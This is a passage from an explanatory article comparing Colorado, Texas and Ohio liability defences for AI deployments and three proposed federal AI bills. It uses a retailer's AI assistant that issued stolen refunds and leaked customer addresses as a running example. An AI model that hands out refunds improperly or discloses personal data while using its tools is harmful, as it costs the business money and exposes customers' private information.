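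Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. Sales material that still advertises a "Colorado safe harbour" for NIST's framework is based on the repealed law.

Texas has a narrower provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through adversarial testing or a complaint, it doesn't need to have followed a framework.

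Neither state wrote its defence for stolen refunds. If the retailer had American customers and the assistant leaked their addresses, the Texas provision wouldn't stop those customers from suing under other laws. Ohio's older defence is much more relevant to such a leak, because it covers lawsuits over data breaches.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger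 state laws.

All three mainly concern the companies that build the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might give some victims a claim against the developer, but it wouldn't relieve a retailer of responsibility for connecting the model to a refund tool.
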